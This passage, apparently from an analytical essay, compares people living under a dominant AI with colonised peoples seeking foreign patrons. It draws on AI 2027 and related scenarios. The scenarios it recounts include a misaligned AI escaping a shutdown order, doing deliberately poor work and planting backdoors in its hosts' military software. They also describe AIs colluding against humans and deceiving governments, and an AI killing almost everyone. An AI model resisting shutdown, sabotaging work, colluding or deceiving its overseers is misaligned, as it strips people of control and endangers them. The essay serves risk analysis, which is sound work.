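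Other writers compare today's technology companies to colonisers. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises Allison Stanger's argument that these firms are repeating the British East India Company's gradual takeover of India, but faster. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reviews work on "data colonialism", the use of data to appropriate human life for profit. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* is closer to the question of a dominant AI because it considers all of humanity vulnerable.

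### What made a patron useful

Five conditions made a patron useful to people under colonial rule. They come from the history of the anticolonial movements, not from the writing on AI.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A rival of comparable power existed beyond the ruler's control | The Soviet Union during the Cold War | Most places after the Soviet collapse |
| The rival gained from the ruler's loss | China, which had no relations with France to protect when it recognised the Algerians | Stalin, who cared more about France than about Vietnam |
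| Help could reach the client | Mozambique, through Tanzania | Malaya, where Britain controlled the sea |
| The client had something to offer | Egypt, with its ports and cotton | Eritrea, once Moscow could have Ethiopia instead |
| The powers did not settle at the client's expense | Algeria, which became independent before France recognised China | West New Guinea in 1962 |

A movement could win without a patron, as in Eritrea and East Timor. But the states those movements fought, Ethiopia and Indonesia, both depended on outsiders, and a dominant AI might not.

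### A ruler without a rival

A single dominant AI would by definition have no comparable rival. Nobody outside could arm its subjects, and it would have no reason to fear their turning to somebody else. In the formula for a colonial ruler's choice, V − C > r × F, the right-hand side would be zero. Only the cost of staying could then lead the AI to give up control, and people would have to impose that cost without outside help.

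Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even this might not be a catastrophe. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people wants zinc that they own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it gains more by stealing unless people can punish the theft. Thompson then assumes they can't. If several AIs compete and people can move between them, each AI limits what it steals, because otherwise its subjects would flee and it would lose their future output. If one AI has trapped everyone but is patient, it still leaves people enough to keep producing. If it has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to live on unless it pays in advance.

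According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they have nowhere to go, and that the AI is short-sighted. This holds only if the AI wants what people produce. If robots can mine zinc more cheaply than people can, a human threat to stop mining is empty, and a rival AI has no reason to take in refugees.

### A rival that courts governments

If there were several powerful AIs, one might gain from helping the people ruled by another. The two AIs might compete for chips, electricity and land, and a direct fight could be too dangerous. Moscow armed the PAIGC under similar conditions, because doing so weakened Portugal, a NATO member, without a war with NATO.

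*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes such a contest. An American AI called Agent-4 is "misaligned", meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, and the US government orders its makers to shut it down. It escapes and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It offers them technology to resist American domination and promises that they can switch it off at any time.

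Washington responds by offering access to a more trustworthy AI, Elara-3, and 15 per cent of American AI computing power, shared among governments that admit American inspectors to their large data centres. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4. Khrushchev and his American rivals courted neutral governments in much the same way.

Agent-4 is also easier to deliver than rifles. It publishes its "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers can run it, and an electrified border fence would not stop the file. But large data centres are hard to hide, so people already living under a dominant AI would have trouble running a model that a patron sent them.

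They would also have trouble trusting an AI patron. A Czechoslovak rifle worked the same way whatever its owner thought of Prague, but Agent-4 can refuse orders or do deliberately poor work, and it secretly builds backdoors into its hosts' military software. A client that accepted such help might come under its control too.

### What could people offer?

Newly independent states could offer a patron votes at the United Nations, harbours and crops. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give reasons to think people will have less to offer as AI improves. They describe how humans could lose influence slowly, without a sudden takeover. In their view, governments serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes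 from AI profits might behave the same way. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, but they think that share could fall towards zero.

That argument concerns citizens and their own state, but it also applies to patrons. An AI that does not need human workers has little reason to support human allies. But for a while, people would control things it could not quickly replace, such as data centres, armies and legal authority. Agent-4 seeks support from governments because they have most of the computing power outside the companies that shut it out. Once robots could build data centres by themselves, human help would lose most of its value to the AI. People would therefore have to bargain early. Cortés's allies were likewise most useful to him before the Aztec capital fell.

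### A bargain between the AIs

In *AI 2027*, the competing AIs bargain with each other in both endings. In the first, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each gains factories and robots by persuading its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People think it will serve both countries, but it serves the goals of the two AIs. Consensus-1 "has no rival", and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

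In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI is loyal to its overseers. China's AI secretly offers it a deal, giving up any claim to Earth in return for a share of the resources in space. It also agrees to let the American AI overthrow the Chinese government. Two years later, China's AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and free elections follow. The protesters get powerful help, but in a world that the United States controls.

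In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, competition also gives way to a bargain. Agent-4 and China's AI estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, so they settle with Elara-3 for three-quarters of space, without telling the governments that trusted them. China's government and other authoritarian governments realise too late that the AIs have betrayed them, and later fall.

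AIs might also be better than Cold War governments at making such a deal last. The Geneva settlement of 1954 soon broke down. In the scenarios, the new chips can run only Consensus-1, so once they make up most of the world's AI chips, a side that broke the agreement would have to work against its own infrastructure. Abandoned clients therefore could not count on the powers quarrelling again to regain a patron.

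All three endings contain a bargain, but this is weak evidence because they come from one group. The later scenario took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and its author is unsure whether the similar ending reflects reality or "a lack of imagination". The endings do suggest that people can survive a bargain, since they keep Earth in the two where one of the bargaining AIs is on their side.

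*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) predicts that AIs will remain divided. It argues that the proof against fully aligning AI with humans also applies to aligning AIs with each other, so people could work with some AIs against harmful ones. But rival powers can make deals without sharing the same goals, as Britain, France and Germany did when they divided Africa.

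### Could people arrange help in advance?

At the end of 2026 no AI is dominant, and developers and governments are still competing. *AI 2027* imagined one American company far ahead of its domestic rivals. But at the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project observed that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so its later scenario puts two American competitors only a month behind the leader.

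For now, people who distrust one system can turn to another. But a lead of a few months could matter much more if AIs take over AI research. At one point in *AI 2027*, the Chinese company is two months behind an American one that is making a year's worth of progress every week. That gap equals more than eight years of progress at the older pace.

Rivals may also act before anyone becomes dominant. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that some leaders may turn to "preventive action" when faced with another country's monopoly on advanced AI. This would help people by protecting them from a ruler they could not later remove, but it might also start a war.

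A less dangerous way to prepare would be to keep several independent developers in business and fit AI chips with devices that let inspectors check how the chips are used. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, such checks work only because people invested in them beforehand. Algeria's provisional government had a similar aim when it planned to post a representative to Beijing. Unlike a representative, though, a chip might physically prevent an AI from breaking an agreement, at least until the AI could make its own chips.

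### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonial rulers depended on voters, soldiers, allies and local workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate, as Portugal's officers did in 1974. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can disobey orders and that AI could replace them. A government defended by drones would not have to fear a revolt by officers tired of war, and a strike by workers it did not need could not harm it.

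Colonised people could also catch up with their rulers. PAIGC fighters learned to use Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union trained Algerian pilots. People under a dominant AI might learn to operate its inventions without ever being able to design anything comparable.

Most colonial powers could withdraw to their home country. France lost Algeria and remained rich. A dominant AI would have no other country to return to, and it might want the land and energy that its subjects were using. It would then be more like the British settlers in Australia, who wanted the land more than the inhabitants' labour, and who stayed. The closest thing to withdrawal in the scenarios is that some of the misaligned AIs are content to take space and leave Earth to others.

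People have one advantage that the colonised lacked. Algerians could not influence what the French wanted before France invaded in 1830, but developers train an AI before it has power and can try to give it goals that people can live with. The better ending of *AI 2027* depends on the American developers succeeding at this after their first attempts fail.
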